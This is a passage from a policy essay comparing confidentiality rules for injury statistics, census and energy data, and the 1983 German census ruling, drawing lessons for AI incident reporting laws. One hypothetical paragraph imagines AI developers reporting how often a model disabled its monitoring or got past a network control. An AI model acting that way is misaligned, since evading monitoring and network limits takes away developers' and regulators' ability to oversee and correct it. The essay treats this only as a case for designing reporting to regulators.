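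A law could protect employees without protecting the company. It could bar anyone from using an engineer's report against her and bar her employer from retaliating, while letting the state sue the developer on other evidence. The engineer might still hesitate, because she could lose her job or the value of her shares if the state sued. But she would be in a better position than under SB 53, which directs her report to the Attorney General.

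Under an FAA scheme for companies, an airline can normally avoid a fine if it reports a violation before the agency discovers it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory fuselage inspections on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several more days, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. Two of the agency's own inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The scheme required the airline to stop the violation in return for leniency, but the supervisor did not enforce that condition. A safe harbour for AI developers would also depend on officials to enforce its conditions if a company reported a model as dangerous but kept running it.

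## Workplace injury data collected by a statistical agency and by an inspectorate

American employers report workplace injuries to two agencies in the Department of Labor, and they copy both reports from the same log. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses its reports only for statistics. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers, uses its reports to help choose whom to inspect. Pilots, by contrast, write their safety reports only for NASA, so NASA can remove the names before the FAA sees anything.

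### One log and two surveys

Most employers with more than ten workers must log any work-related injury or illness that needs more than first aid, and post a yearly summary for their staff. Since 1972 the Bureau of Labor Statistics has asked a sample of workplaces to copy figures from the log onto a survey form. It promises to use the figures only for statistical purposes, and a statistical confidentiality act now forbids it to publish figures that identify a workplace without the employer's written consent.

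GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the Bureau kept this promise even towards OSHA. OSHA therefore knew which industries were dangerous but not which factories. It picked workplaces at random from the 200 worst industries, so inspectors were as likely to visit a careful factory as a careless one. At the 1996 inspection rate, OSHA and the states would have needed 75 years to visit every workplace once.

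In 1987 a National Research Council panel suggested that OSHA could get figures for individual workplaces through an administrative data system like the tax authority's. OSHA first sent out its own annual survey in 1996, to about 80,000 workplaces in manufacturing and other high-risk industries. Its questions matched the wording of part of the Bureau's form, and an employer in both samples could fill in one carbon form and send a copy to each agency. But OSHA did not promise confidentiality, because it thought public-records law might require it to release the data.

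Employers disagreed about what OSHA should do with the figures. In the final rule on its survey, OSHA (1997) quotes a manufacturer that wanted them used only for statistics, and a small-business federation that wanted the opposite and opposed their use for research. Some commenters argued that choosing inspection targets from employers' own reports would violate the privilege against self-incrimination, and OSHA cited *Shapiro* in response. A construction workers' health fund said that having employers report to an agency that may inspect them based on those reports was "a prescription for mis-reporting". OSHA agreed that misreporting could make the data less valuable, but thought it could limit this through training, error checks and on-site inspections of the records.

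### Choosing whom to inspect

The American Trucking Associations and others sued over the first survey in March 1996. A federal court ruled that OSHA could not penalise employers for ignoring it, because OSHA had not yet issued a final rule. OSHA issued the rule in February 1997 and settled the case the same month. It agreed not to base enforcement on the figures it had already collected in 1996, though it could use them for other purposes. The restriction did not apply to data from later years.

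OSHA used the 1997 survey for enforcement. It listed about 12,500 workplaces that had reported at least seven injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers that led to lost working time or restricted duties, almost double the national average. It scheduled the worst 500 for inspection and invited about 12,000 to join a Cooperative Compliance Program. Employers that joined had to set up an effective safety programme, and their chance of being inspected fell to 30%, or to 10% if they were small and took free advice. Those that declined stayed on the inspection list. According to OSHA, more than 89% of those invited agreed to join.

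The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in February 1998 a federal appeals court halted the programme after OSHA had completed 89 of the 500 inspections. The court struck it down the following year because OSHA had adopted it without asking for public comment. Both lawsuits concerned OSHA's procedures, and neither stopped it from using employers' reports to choose whom to inspect. Its later Site-Specific Targeting programme used reports this way for years, with a list of about 4,100 workplaces, according to Safety+Health's *Recordkeeping results*.

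A cut-off of this kind can give an employer a strong reason to leave a single injury off the log. Suppose a factory with 100 full-time workers has seven serious injuries in a year, which puts it on the list. If a manager classifies one of them as needing only first aid, the rate falls to six and the factory drops off. One company pointed out to OSHA that a single medical case at a plant with 20 employees produces a rate of about 5, even if it is the plant's first in several years.

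Employers could also have stayed off the list by not answering the 1997 survey. OSHA had announced that it would not cite anyone for ignoring it, although it might subpoena the records or send an inspector to examine them. About 88% of the workplaces responded anyway. OSHA would have noticed a refusal to answer more easily than an injury left out of the log, which it usually could not see.

### Publishing each workplace's injuries

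OSHA stopped collecting data through this survey after 2011. It has published the participating workplaces' injury rates in a searchable public database that lists each workplace by name and address.

In 2016 OSHA issued a rule that required many employers to submit their injury and illness records electronically every year, and it planned to post the records online. *Prospects for Combining Survey and Non-Survey Data Sources to Improve Estimated Counts* (Pierce 2017), a paper from the Bureau, calculated that the affected workplaces employed about 42% of the private-sector workers within the scope of the Bureau's survey but had 65% of the recorded injuries and illnesses.

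The rule originally required workplaces with 250 or more employees to submit details of each case. OSHA withdrew that requirement in 2019, citing workers' privacy, and brought back a version of it in 2023. According to OSHA's *ITA data users guide*, workplaces with 100 or more employees in listed high-risk industries must send case details. Workplaces with 250 or more employees must send an annual summary if their industry has to keep a log, as must those with 20 to 249 employees in certain industries. A comparison by OSHA shows how far its collection now differs from the Bureau's.

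| | Bureau's survey | OSHA's electronic collection |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A random sample of about 230,000 workplaces | More than 370,000 workplaces in 2024, selected by size and industry |
| Main uses | Statistics | Finding hazardous workplaces, and informing workers, customers and researchers |
| What the public can see | Estimates by industry, state and type of injury | Each workplace's name, address and injury totals, and details of many cases |
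| Checks | Staff follow up unusual figures with employers | OSHA publishes most data with minimal review |

Publication lets customers and job applicants look up a company's injuries, which gives the employer a reason to prevent injuries and another reason to keep them off the log. Either response could lower the reported count, so OSHA can't judge the policy from that count alone.

About 40% of the workplaces in the Bureau's sample now also had to send the same information to OSHA. *Data Linkage in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Galantucci, 2021) reports that the White House budget office asked the Bureau to reduce this duplication. If the Bureau can match a workplace to an OSHA record, it now takes the summary figures from OSHA instead of asking the employer again. OSHA still cannot see the Bureau's returns, but for matched workplaces the confidential survey relies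 on figures that employers gave to an inspectorate knowing it would publish them.

### How many injuries the confidential survey misses

Researchers can check the Bureau's survey against claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work. In Washington State, the injured worker and a health care provider start the claim, so it doesn't depend on the employer's log.

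Studies that linked individual cases in the two sources found that the survey missed between 25% and 78% of the injuries in compensation records. Studies that compared only the totals put the gap at 3% to 16%. Linking cases is difficult partly because compensation records often identify the company but not the site. Suppose the Bureau surveys one of a company's three warehouses, which reports eight of its ten injuries, and the other two have 20 injuries between them. A researcher who can't tell the sites apart would conclude that the survey captured eight of 30 injuries, or 27%, when it actually captured 80% of those at the surveyed warehouse.

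Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers’ Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, reduced this problem by using Washington's unemployment insurance records. The Bureau draws its sample from those records, so the researchers could identify the surveyed workplaces and the people likely to work there. They matched survey cases from 2003–2011 to compensation claims by name, date of birth and date of injury. The survey had captured about 70% of eligible claims. Unreported claims were about twice as common at large construction employers as at large manufacturers, so the published figures understate injuries more in construction than in manufacturing.

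The remaining 30% understates the undercount, because some injured workers never claim compensation. A study of six states, summarised in *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data*, estimated that the compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries that led to lost working time, and the Bureau's survey missed almost 340,000. The survey is therefore far from complete, even though the Bureau can't pass its returns to an inspector.

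### Why injuries are missing

Some employers leave out injuries because they don't understand the rules. In 2011, Wuellner and Bonauto interviewed the people who kept injury records at 110 Washington workplaces that had taken part in the Bureau's 2008 survey. The interviewers worked for the state department that oversees compensation insurance, and promised not to share the answers with the state's safety inspectorate. Only 11 of the 110 workplaces followed all four recordkeeping rules that the interviewers asked about (Wuellner and Bonauto, 2014, *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*). Of the 53 that used and supervised temporary workers, only 19 would have recorded those workers' injuries correctly.

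However, misunderstanding the rules did not by itself explain which workplaces under-reported. The 42 that had left out compensation claims broke each of the four rules about as often as the 68 that had reported every claim. But 33% of the under-reporters used injury figures to judge the performance of supervisors or record keepers, compared with 13% of the complete reporters. Under-reporters were also more likely to run several shifts, which may make it harder to keep track of injuries. The percentages are rough, because the sample was small and more than half of the workplaces contacted did not take part, but they suggest that a company's own use of injury figures can distort its log, regardless of how the government uses them.

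For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), GAO surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialised in occupational health. Of these, 67% had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury, and 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep an injury off the log. One respondent described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

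Many employers also rewarded their staff for low injury rates. Most of the practitioners thought these rewards encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes hid injuries because of them. A worker who reported an injury could lose a prize for herself and her colleagues. GAO's discussion of why employers failed to record injuries stressed insurance premiums and the need for a low injury rate to win contracts, not fear of inspection. A stricter promise of confidentiality from OSHA would do little to change these incentives.

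Employers were also under-recording before OSHA began its own survey in 1996. An earlier GAO review, based on work done in 1987 and 1988, cites two studies in which about a quarter of employers had under-recorded injuries or illnesses. The survey therefore can't have been the original cause, but enforcement could still have contributed, because OSHA's inspectors could already read the logs when they visited.

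### Checks on what employers tell OSHA

OSHA tests the accuracy of employers' records by auditing a sample of workplaces. In 753 audits of records for 2003–2005, a contractor found that the logs were more than 90% accurate. This figure and the 70% that Wuellner and colleagues found measure different things. The auditors examined larger workplaces in high-risk industries, and they relied on documents supplied by the employer and interviews with workers. They interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, and usually fewer than OSHA's procedures recommended. They also arrived about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. The auditors would probably have missed injuries that workers never reported to their employers.

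The most direct test of confidentiality's effect would compare the injuries the same employer reported to the Bureau and to OSHA for the same year. Galantucci's team linked records from the two collections to identify which belonged to the same workplace. It treated equal injury counts as evidence of a match, so its matches can't be used to measure how often the counts differed.

Pierce made a narrower comparison, using a separate rule that requires employers to tell OSHA promptly when an injured worker is hospitalized. He searched OSHA's records for 3,799 hospital cases that employers had reported to the Bureau for 2015 and found only 20–25% of them. His method could miss true matches because names and addresses differ between the two sources, but the totals also suggest that employers did not report most cases to OSHA. OSHA had received 7,523 reports, about a third of the 22,900 cases that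 the Bureau's survey implied.

This shows that employers told the Bureau about many serious injuries that they had not reported to OSHA. It is weaker evidence that they were hiding the injuries. Larger workplaces were much more likely to have reported to OSHA, and some small employers may not have known that they had to report single hospital admissions, a duty that began only at the start of that year. An employer that wanted to conceal an injury from OSHA would also have had a reason to keep it off the log, which inspectors can demand. Pierce expected less under-reporting under the electronic rule because it applies to larger workplaces.

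### When confidentiality covers only one copy

An employer who leaves an injury off the log to avoid an inspection also keeps it out of the Bureau's survey. To report the injury only to the Bureau, the employer would have to keep a second, accurate log, which OSHA could ask to see. A safety statistician told Safety+Health that businesses probably do not keep two sets of records. The Bureau's promise of confidentiality may still persuade employers to answer the survey, and about 89% do, but their answers will omit any injury they left off the log.

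How much of the undercount comes from fear of inspection remains unknown. OSHA added three industry groups to its survey in 1998, and researchers could have used this change to find out. They could have checked whether employers in those industries began to omit more compensation claims than employers in industries that OSHA had left out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tried to avoid relying on the employer's log. It reports that it piloted a survey of households in 2017–2018.

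Moran's bill has the same weakness, because it would protect a developer's report but not the internal records behind it. If engineers write less down for fear of a subpoena, the protected report will be less complete too, and researchers will often have no equivalent of workers' compensation claims to check it against.

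## US business statistics sought by antitrust enforcers

Until 1962, the US Census Bureau's promise of confidentiality to businesses covered the form that a company sent to the Bureau but not the copy that the company kept, a gap much like the one in Moran's bill. In the late 1950s antitrust investigators began demanding those copies, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that they could have them. Congress closed the gap a year later, but only for the Census Bureau. In 1991 the Justice Department claimed a right to company data held by another statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA). Federal agencies in general had no firm legal basis for promising confidentiality until 2002.

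### Why investigators wanted the census forms

A 1909 law limited the use of manufacturers' census returns to statistics. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes an earlier dispute in which the Census Bureau's director refused to show the returns to his own department's corporate investigators, and the cabinet supported him. Congress set the 1909 protection aside during the Second World War by letting the Commerce Secretary give census data to any agency that needed them for the war. That exception ended in 1947.

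In the late 1950s, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked to see the census returns of companies they suspected of antitrust violations. Ed Goldfield, an assistant director of the Census Bureau, refused. He pointed out that the FTC had its own power to question companies, so it could copy the census form, put its own name at the top and send it out.

By Goldfield's account, the FTC staff replied that this would not work. A company answering the FTC would feel that it was testifying against itself, whereas it had probably filled in the census form truthfully because it trusted the promise of confidentiality. The staff wanted to show a court "what the company honestly reported against itself". Goldfield was recalling this conversation more than 30 years later, so the wording may not be exact, but his account explains why the FTC would fight for information it could have demanded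 directly. The promise had made the census answers reliable, which gave investigators a reason to get around the promise. This could not have worked for long, because companies would have filled in later census forms with the FTC in mind.

The FTC then learned that the Bureau sent companies a spare form to keep, so that they could answer questions about their return and consult it for the next census. The FTC began to subpoena these copies.

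### The St. Regis case

In 1956, the FTC started asking the St. Regis Paper Company about its purchases of other companies. After more than two years of partial answers, it ordered St. Regis to file special reports and to include copies of its census returns. The company refused to provide the copies. The census form carried the assurance that it "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation."

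Federal agencies disagreed about whether the law protected the copies. The Census Bureau, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office thought that it did, while the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division thought that it did not. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, agreed with the Census Bureau and conceded the point. Six justices nevertheless ruled for the FTC on that point in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961).

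Justice Clark's majority opinion rested on the wording of the Census Act, which forbade Commerce Department officials to use returns for anything but statistics or to show them to outsiders. The Act did not mention copies held by companies, and Clark held that neither the assurance on the form nor a presidential proclamation could extend it. He thought courts should not suppress relevant evidence unless a statute clearly told them to. Congress had shown that it could write such a statute when it barred the use of railroads' and truckers' accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Clark also reasoned that the FTC could make St. Regis supply the same information from its business records, so using the copy only saved work for the agency and the company.

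Justice Black, writing for the three dissenters, asked what a business would have understood the government to be promising. The Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate companies, so a promise not to use their data for those purposes would have given them no protection if it bound only the Bureau. Black thought the promise had to bind every part of the government that did tax, investigate or regulate companies, and he accused the majority of "picayunish haggling" over its scope.

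Black's reading is closer to how an ordinary businessman would have understood the form, but a company's lawyer has to plan for Clark's, which makes any assurance outside the statute nearly worthless in court. St. Regis also had to pay $100 a day for refusing to hand over the copies and leaving other questions unanswered. The penalty ran from July 1959 to February 1961 and came to about $57,000, even though another federal appeals court had accepted the same argument about census copies in 1960.

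The justices' private papers suggest that most justices cared little about the effect on statistics. Anderson and Seltzer found that Clark devoted seven pages of an eight-page memorandum to the company's stalling and the fine. Chief Justice Warren had doubts about the copies but thought the issue "not so terribly important", partly because a company that wanted to thwart the FTC could destroy its copies. If companies had done that, the Census Bureau could no longer have checked doubtful answers with them.

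### Warnings about cooperation and the 1962 amendment

In June 1961, while the case was pending, Census Bureau director Richard Scammon had already warned the Justice Department that the lawsuits had made companies suspicious of the Bureau's promises. He wrote that some of the largest had stopped sending reports for a few basic statistical series and that others were more reluctant to volunteer data. He also worried about delay, because the Bureau needed figures before companies had audited them and wanted companies to send them without first asking a lawyer what they might imply under other laws.

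Scammon's letter is the best evidence from the time that the subpoenas reduced cooperation, but it is weak. He was trying to stop another subpoena, against a banana company, and he didn't say how many reports were missing. Still, if even two or three very large manufacturers had stopped reporting, the totals for their industries could have become useless.

After the ruling, the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service held two days of hearings on bills to protect the copies (*Confidentiality of Census Reports*, 1962). Scammon testified that if companies thought their answers might be used against them, they would send the Bureau reports as "dubious" as people could devise. Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, instead wanted Congress to open the Bureau's own files to antitrust enforcers. He objected that secrecy between departments reduced law enforcement to a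 game of "blind man's buff".

Celler was right that secrecy slows investigations. If the Bureau has figures showing that one company dominates a market but can't share them, investigators must spend months establishing the same fact. But his proposal assumed that companies would keep supplying the same figures, which was the point in dispute.

Congress sided with Scammon, and President Kennedy signed the amendment in October 1962. It forbids any government department or official, except the Commerce Secretary for census purposes, to require a company's retained copy of a census report. It also makes such copies "immune from legal process" and bars their use in any lawsuit or administrative proceeding without the company's consent. The amendment is much more explicit than the ban in Moran's bill, and it also stops private plaintiffs from obtaining the copies. Investigators can still subpoena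 the company's underlying accounts, so they lose a convenient and candid summary but can still prove their case.

### Oil companies and the Justice Department

The amendment protected only census reports. Oil companies filed their statistical returns with other agencies, and antitrust lawyers had already read some of those returns without the companies' knowledge.

After fuel prices jumped during the Suez crisis, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department in February 1957 for all its petroleum files. These included forms that companies had voluntarily submitted to the Bureau of Mines. By ticking a box on the form, a company could keep its data confidential from everyone except defence agencies. The Bureau's director suggested that the Justice Department subpoena the companies instead. The Interior Department supported him at first, but in September it gave Brownell's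 staff access. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies the following May, and in February 1960 a judge acquitted them all as soon as the prosecution finished presenting its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the confidential data played a part in the trial.

Statistical standards officials in the White House budget office opposed the transfer but decided they could not stop it. One of them, Peyton Stapp, wrote that "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better". The companies apparently did not know about the transfer, so the lack of any recorded drop in their cooperation is not evidence of how they would have reacted if they had.

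EIA, created in 1977, inherited the problem. According to Justice Powell in *Shell Oil Company v. Department of Energy*, it required 27 energy companies to answer about 7,200 requests for information. Eight of the companies challenged the order in court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1981. Powell dissented because the Department of Energy gave the data on request to antitrust enforcers at the Justice Department and the FTC. In 1980, EIA had adopted a policy that, with a few exceptions, let agencies outside the Department of Energy see an identifiable company's data only for statistical purposes.

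Other agencies accepted this policy for a decade. Then the Antitrust Division began investigating a jump in heating-oil prices in December 1989 and, later, the rise in gasoline prices after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It asked EIA for prices, production and other data on named companies. EIA offered totals but refused the company records because it feared companies would send it worse data in the future.

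On 20 March 1991, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel ruled that a 1974 energy statute required EIA to provide the records, so EIA could not legally keep the promise it had made. The National Research Council's *Statistical Data on Organizations* (1993) reports that the President's counsel was sympathetic to changing the law for the future but would not recommend that the President make the Justice Department withdraw its request.

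GAO found in 1993 that the Justice Department had closed both investigations after receiving some data from EIA, but none of the company-specific records it had won the right to obtain. Its lawyers had bought more detailed wholesale price data from private sources. They still maintained that they were entitled to the records and would ask for them again if an investigation required it.

### What companies did when the promise changed

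In August 1991, EIA told about 25,000 respondents by letter that it could no longer keep its policy. By January 1992 it had received about 50 letters and 200 telephone calls, so at most 1% of the respondents had complained or asked a question. The National Research Council reports that by the end of 1992 EIA had observed no effect on how completely or promptly companies responded.

This is the only episode here with anything like a measurement before and after a change in the promise, and it gives little support to the fear that companies would stop cooperating. But most of the surveys were compulsory, so companies could not legally refuse to answer them, and a form returned complete and on time can still contain convenient estimates. No one appears to have compared the accuracy of the answers before and after the letter. The National Research Council also thought the real test would come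 only if EIA handed over a company's data and the trade press reported it.

The ruling had a clearer effect on data sharing between agencies. Because EIA could not guarantee confidentiality, other statistical agencies would not share their lists of businesses with it, so it had to build and maintain its own at considerable expense.

EIA also had to change what it told companies. Its old notices mentioned that it might release data to other federal agencies, but a company had to look up a complex policy in the Federal Register to find out when. A later notice to electricity companies, *Confidentiality of Information on EIA Electric Power Surveys*, stated openly that other agencies could obtain company data for official use, "which may include enforcement of Federal law".

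Most respondents seem to have missed this kind of warning. Bournazian reports on 2015 interviews with 57 people who filled in EIA's forms in *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing*. Half of the confidentiality text in the survey instructions explained that EIA had to share company data for purposes such as law enforcement, yet 67% of the interviewees did not know that it shared data with other departments. When the interviewers told them, 74% had no concerns. More of them worried about sharing with university researchers (39%) than with other federal agencies (26%).

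Respondents' main reason for wanting confidentiality was competition, which 77% mentioned. Just over half understood "confidential" to mean that EIA would keep the data from the public or competitors, while 37% thought it meant that nobody outside EIA would see the data, which was more than they had been promised.

These answers come from the 23% of companies that agreed to take part, and an EIA employee wrote the study. The interviewees had completed the forms themselves but may know little about their employer's legal risks. At a frontier AI developer, lawyers would probably read both the incident report and the accompanying notice closely, so if the developer was candid, it probably wouldn't be because nobody had read the warning. The interviews also covered attitudes, so they can't show whether a stronger pledge would have changed anyone's answers. Bournazian cites earlier research which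 found that respondents' trust depends more on their confidence in the agency's integrity than on the wording of its pledge. If that holds for AI developers, copying a well-drafted pledge would earn a new office little trust until it had kept that pledge.

### The 2002 Act

The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* let other federal agencies promise confidentiality with the same force as the Census Bureau. Congress re-enacted it in a 2018 statute, and the current version took effect in July 2019. The Act now protects the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury survey, among others.

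The protection applies when an agency collects data under a pledge of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency may use the data to describe or make estimates about groups, such as an industry or the whole economy. It may not use identifiable data for a "nonstatistical purpose", which the Act defines as any administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory or other purpose that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent. Releasing the data under the Freedom of Information Act also counts as nonstatistical. An agency that may want to use data for nonstatistical purposes must tell the public before collecting them.

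This definition covers derivative use better than Moran's bill. Under it, an official who reads a company's return and then decides to subpoena its server logs has used identifiable data for law enforcement, even if the return never appears in court. Congress's findings, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3571*, describe the pledge as an assurance that agencies will not use the information against the respondent "in any agency action".

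Under the two main exceptions, the agency may disclose identifiable data for another purpose if the respondent gives informed consent, and it may pass a return to the authorities so that they can prosecute the respondent for lying in it. The second resembles the clause in Moran's bill that lets Commerce use a report to enforce the reporting duty.

According to FindLaw's *Confidential information protection*, an official or contractor who wilfully discloses protected information to someone not entitled to it commits a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. These penalties are much heavier than those for leaking the American compute reports. But because the felony covers disclosure, an official who used a return to choose a target for investigation, without telling anyone, would break the Act but might not commit the felony.

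The Act has another gap. Its ban on disclosure binds agencies and covers data they have acquired. It has no clear equivalent of the 1962 amendment, so a court that followed Clark's reasoning in *St. Regis* could let an investigator demand the company's own copy of the same return. The table shows what each set of rules leaves open to a federal antitrust investigator.

| Rules | Return held by the agency | Company's copy | Company's underlying records |
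|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, after *St. Regis* | Closed | Open | Open |
| Census Bureau, since the 1962 amendment | Closed | Closed | Open |
| EIA, after the 1991 opinion | Open | Open | Open |
| Surveys under the 2002 Act | Closed | Probably open | Open |

EIA no longer has to give the Justice Department company records from surveys conducted under the 2002 Act. But Bournazian reports that the Act covered only about 20% of the survey information EIA collected. Exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act were the only protection for most of the rest, and they do not stop antitrust lawyers from obtaining records. Other departments, Congress and state governments have legal rights to EIA's data, and EIA can't give the statistical pledge for a survey that has to serve them too.

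Agencies have also had to revise their confidentiality pledges. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) announced new wording that a change in the law required. By 2018, the EIA was telling companies in nine of its surveys that it would use their answers "for statistical purposes only".

### Whether an AI regulator could use the Act

Any federal executive agency, including a regulator, can offer the Act's confidentiality pledge. The U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency* defines "agency" broadly and does not limit the pledge to statistical offices. The Commerce Department could therefore offer it to AI developers without new legislation, though it would need separate authority to require them to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services could not, because it is not a federal agency.

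The pledge would suit a survey of near misses. Commerce might ask eight developers each quarter how often a model had disabled its monitoring or got past a network control. If the total rose from 40 to 90, Commerce could publish the figure, warn every developer and propose a rule for the whole industry. In the earlier reporting model, the chance that a survey response led to a sanction would fall close to zero, apart from the risk that someone demanded the copy the developer kept.

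The same pledge would make most incident reports useless for their immediate purpose. If 60 of the 90 cases came from one developer, Commerce's statisticians could ask the developer to check the number, but Commerce's safety officials could not use the report to order repairs. If a developer reported that somebody had stolen its model's weights, Commerce could not tell the FBI unless the developer consented. A developer that wanted help would consent, but one that had been careless might not. Compute reports have a similar problem, because a regulator needs to know which developer crossed the threshold before applying the extra duties.

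Commerce would therefore have to collect two sets of information, one with the statistical pledge and one without, and use different staff for each. It could demand the same facts again under its regulatory powers, as Goldfield had advised the FTC to do. Developers might then give a vague account to the regulator and a frank one to the statisticians or, if they feared having to hand over their own copies, give the vague one to both.

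With so few developers, even totals could reveal a company's figures. The National Research Council notes that one or two large businesses can dominate a published figure, which is why agencies have released almost no detailed records from business surveys. If three developers reported a total of 9 × 10^26 training operations, one that had used 2 × 10^26 would know that the other two had used 7 × 10^26 combined. With a good outside estimate of one rival's figure, it could then work out the other's. Commerce might have to withhold the total or publish only a wide range.

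EIA will soon face a similar choice with data centres. In March 2026, it announced voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies that operate data centres in Texas, Washington state and the region around Washington, DC. The questions cover electricity consumption, site characteristics and server measurements (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *EIA launches pilot survey on energy use at data centers*, 2026). In April, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it planned to develop a mandatory survey.

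The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wants the survey partly to hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. Seven technology companies had pledged in March to provide or buy the new generating capacity they needed. Checking whether a company had kept its pledge would be a nonstatistical purpose. If EIA conducts the survey under the 2002 Act, it can publish how much electricity the data centres in a region use, but it can't use a company's return to hold that company to account. If EIA conducts the survey outside the Act, its duty to share data could let the Justice Department, or officials who enforce chip export rules, request each company's electricity and server figures and use them to estimate its computing power.

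## Personal records put to administrative use: the West German census and US tax data

Governments have also used personal records in ways that the people who supplied them did not expect. In 1983 West Germany's constitutional court stopped officials from using census forms to correct local population registers. In 2025 the US tax authority gave immigration officials the addresses of 47,289 taxpayers. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau then helped other agencies find Japanese Americans. These records were about people rather than companies, but the cases show how long different kinds of legal promises of confidentiality last, which an AI developer would want to know before relying on one.

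### The 1983 census law and the boycott

West Germany planned a full census for the spring of 1983 and could fine people who did not answer. Local authorities also kept registers of who lived where, which were often wrong because people moved without telling anyone or registered in several places. The registers affected political representation and federal payments to the states, so officials had good reason to correct them. Section 9 of the census law let them use census data to do so, and for other administrative tasks.

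| Clause | What it allowed | The court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 9(1) | Local authorities could compare answers with the population register and correct it | Void |
| 9(2) | Ministries, and bodies they designated, could receive individual answers without names | Void |
| 9(3) | Municipalities could receive individual answers without names, for planning and environmental protection | Void |
| 9(4) | Publicly employed researchers could receive individual answers without names or addresses | Upheld |

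Section 9(1) also barred officials from using the information to take measures against the person who had supplied it, but this use restriction was easy to get around. Suppose a young man had registered in West Berlin to avoid the draft but lived in Hamburg. If he gave his Hamburg address on the census form, the registration office could correct its records and pass the new address to other authorities. An official looking for conscripts would then find him in the register without seeing the census form. The young man would have had great difficulty proving this derivative use.

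Some authorities made the census look like an inspection. *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted* (Frohman, 2012), a history of the census protests, describes how Munich offered census takers a bonus for each unregistered resident they found, and twice as much if the resident was a foreigner. In September 1982 a pacifist group called for a boycott but attracted little support. A second campaign, which began in Hamburg, spread quickly, and by early March 1983 its organisers counted 400 local groups.

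In a survey for the Interior Ministry that autumn, 45% of respondents disagreed that everyone should fill in the form, and half opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information. Even among supporters of the governing conservatives, 40% had that fear. The survey took place after months of publicity and the court's halt to the census, so it probably overstates how many people would have objected unprompted.

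The register clause alone can't explain the boycott. The previous census law, in 1970, had also let local authorities correct their registers, and that census asked more questions. By 1983 people were much more aware of what computers could do with personal data, and the police had built a national database while hunting left-wing terrorists. People can therefore come to reject the same data rule they once accepted if they grow to distrust the government or its technology.

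### Why the court separated statistics from administration

The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to begin. Its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* then recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that individuals may in principle decide who receives their personal data and for what purpose. The court derived this right from human dignity and the free development of the personality. It accepted that the state could override the right for a census, and upheld the questions and the duty to answer them.

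The court's objection to section 9 began with the difference between collecting personal data to act on individual cases and collecting it for statistics. In the first case, the law must specify the purpose precisely and forbid other uses, including uses by other agencies. Statistics can't meet that requirement, because nobody knows in advance every question a government will want a census to answer. The law must instead protect people by requiring that their answers be kept confidential and made anonymous as soon as possible.

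When a census also corrected the register, people had to answer questions with no fixed purpose, and officials could act on the answers before making them anonymous. Registration offices had to share data with other authorities, so a citizen reading the law could not tell who would eventually use an answer or why. Sections 9(2) and 9(3) were also unclear because they did not specify whether recipients could use the data for administration or only for statistics.

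The court also thought that mixing the two purposes would damage the statistics. People who did not trust the authorities to protect their answers might not answer truthfully, and distrust would eventually make them less willing to cooperate. This was a prediction, since nobody had yet filled in the forms. The court held that the ban on measures against individuals "falls short" because it did not make up for the harm to the statistics or the weaker protection of respondents.

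The judgment required the legislature to separate the census from the rest of local government. Statistical offices could pass on identifiable answers only for statistical work, and only to a body that protected them equally well. Census offices had to keep names and addresses apart from the answers and delete them as early as possible. Census takers could not have a conflict of interest or work close to home. The government also had to tell people their rights in writing.

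The court allowed laws that collect personal data for both statistics and administration, provided that officials tell people which administrative tasks the data will serve, use it only for those tasks and protect people against self-incrimination. The EU AI Act's incident reports serve both learning and enforcement, and a German engineer named in one might invoke this reasoning. A company would have a weaker claim, because the court based the right to control one's personal data on human dignity and personality.

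### The 1987 census under the new rules

Parliament passed a new census law in November 1985. An official leaflet, *Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, claimed that the law's highest aim was to meet the court's requirements in full. Registration offices now gave the census offices names and addresses to help organise the count, instead of receiving corrections from it. Staff could not do other administrative work while assigned to a census office. Statistical offices stored names and answers in separate rooms, and had to destroy the forms within two weeks of establishing each state's official population.

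Protesters organised a second boycott anyway, with the Green party as its most prominent supporter. Some refused to hand in the form. Others delayed, gave false answers or overwhelmed the census office with correspondence, which became known as the soft boycott. Petra Kelly, a Green politician, asked her local office to answer 125 questions before she decided whether to fill in the form.

The federal government's figures come mainly from its report to parliament (Bundesregierung 1988). They measure several kinds of resistance, and none measures distrust alone.

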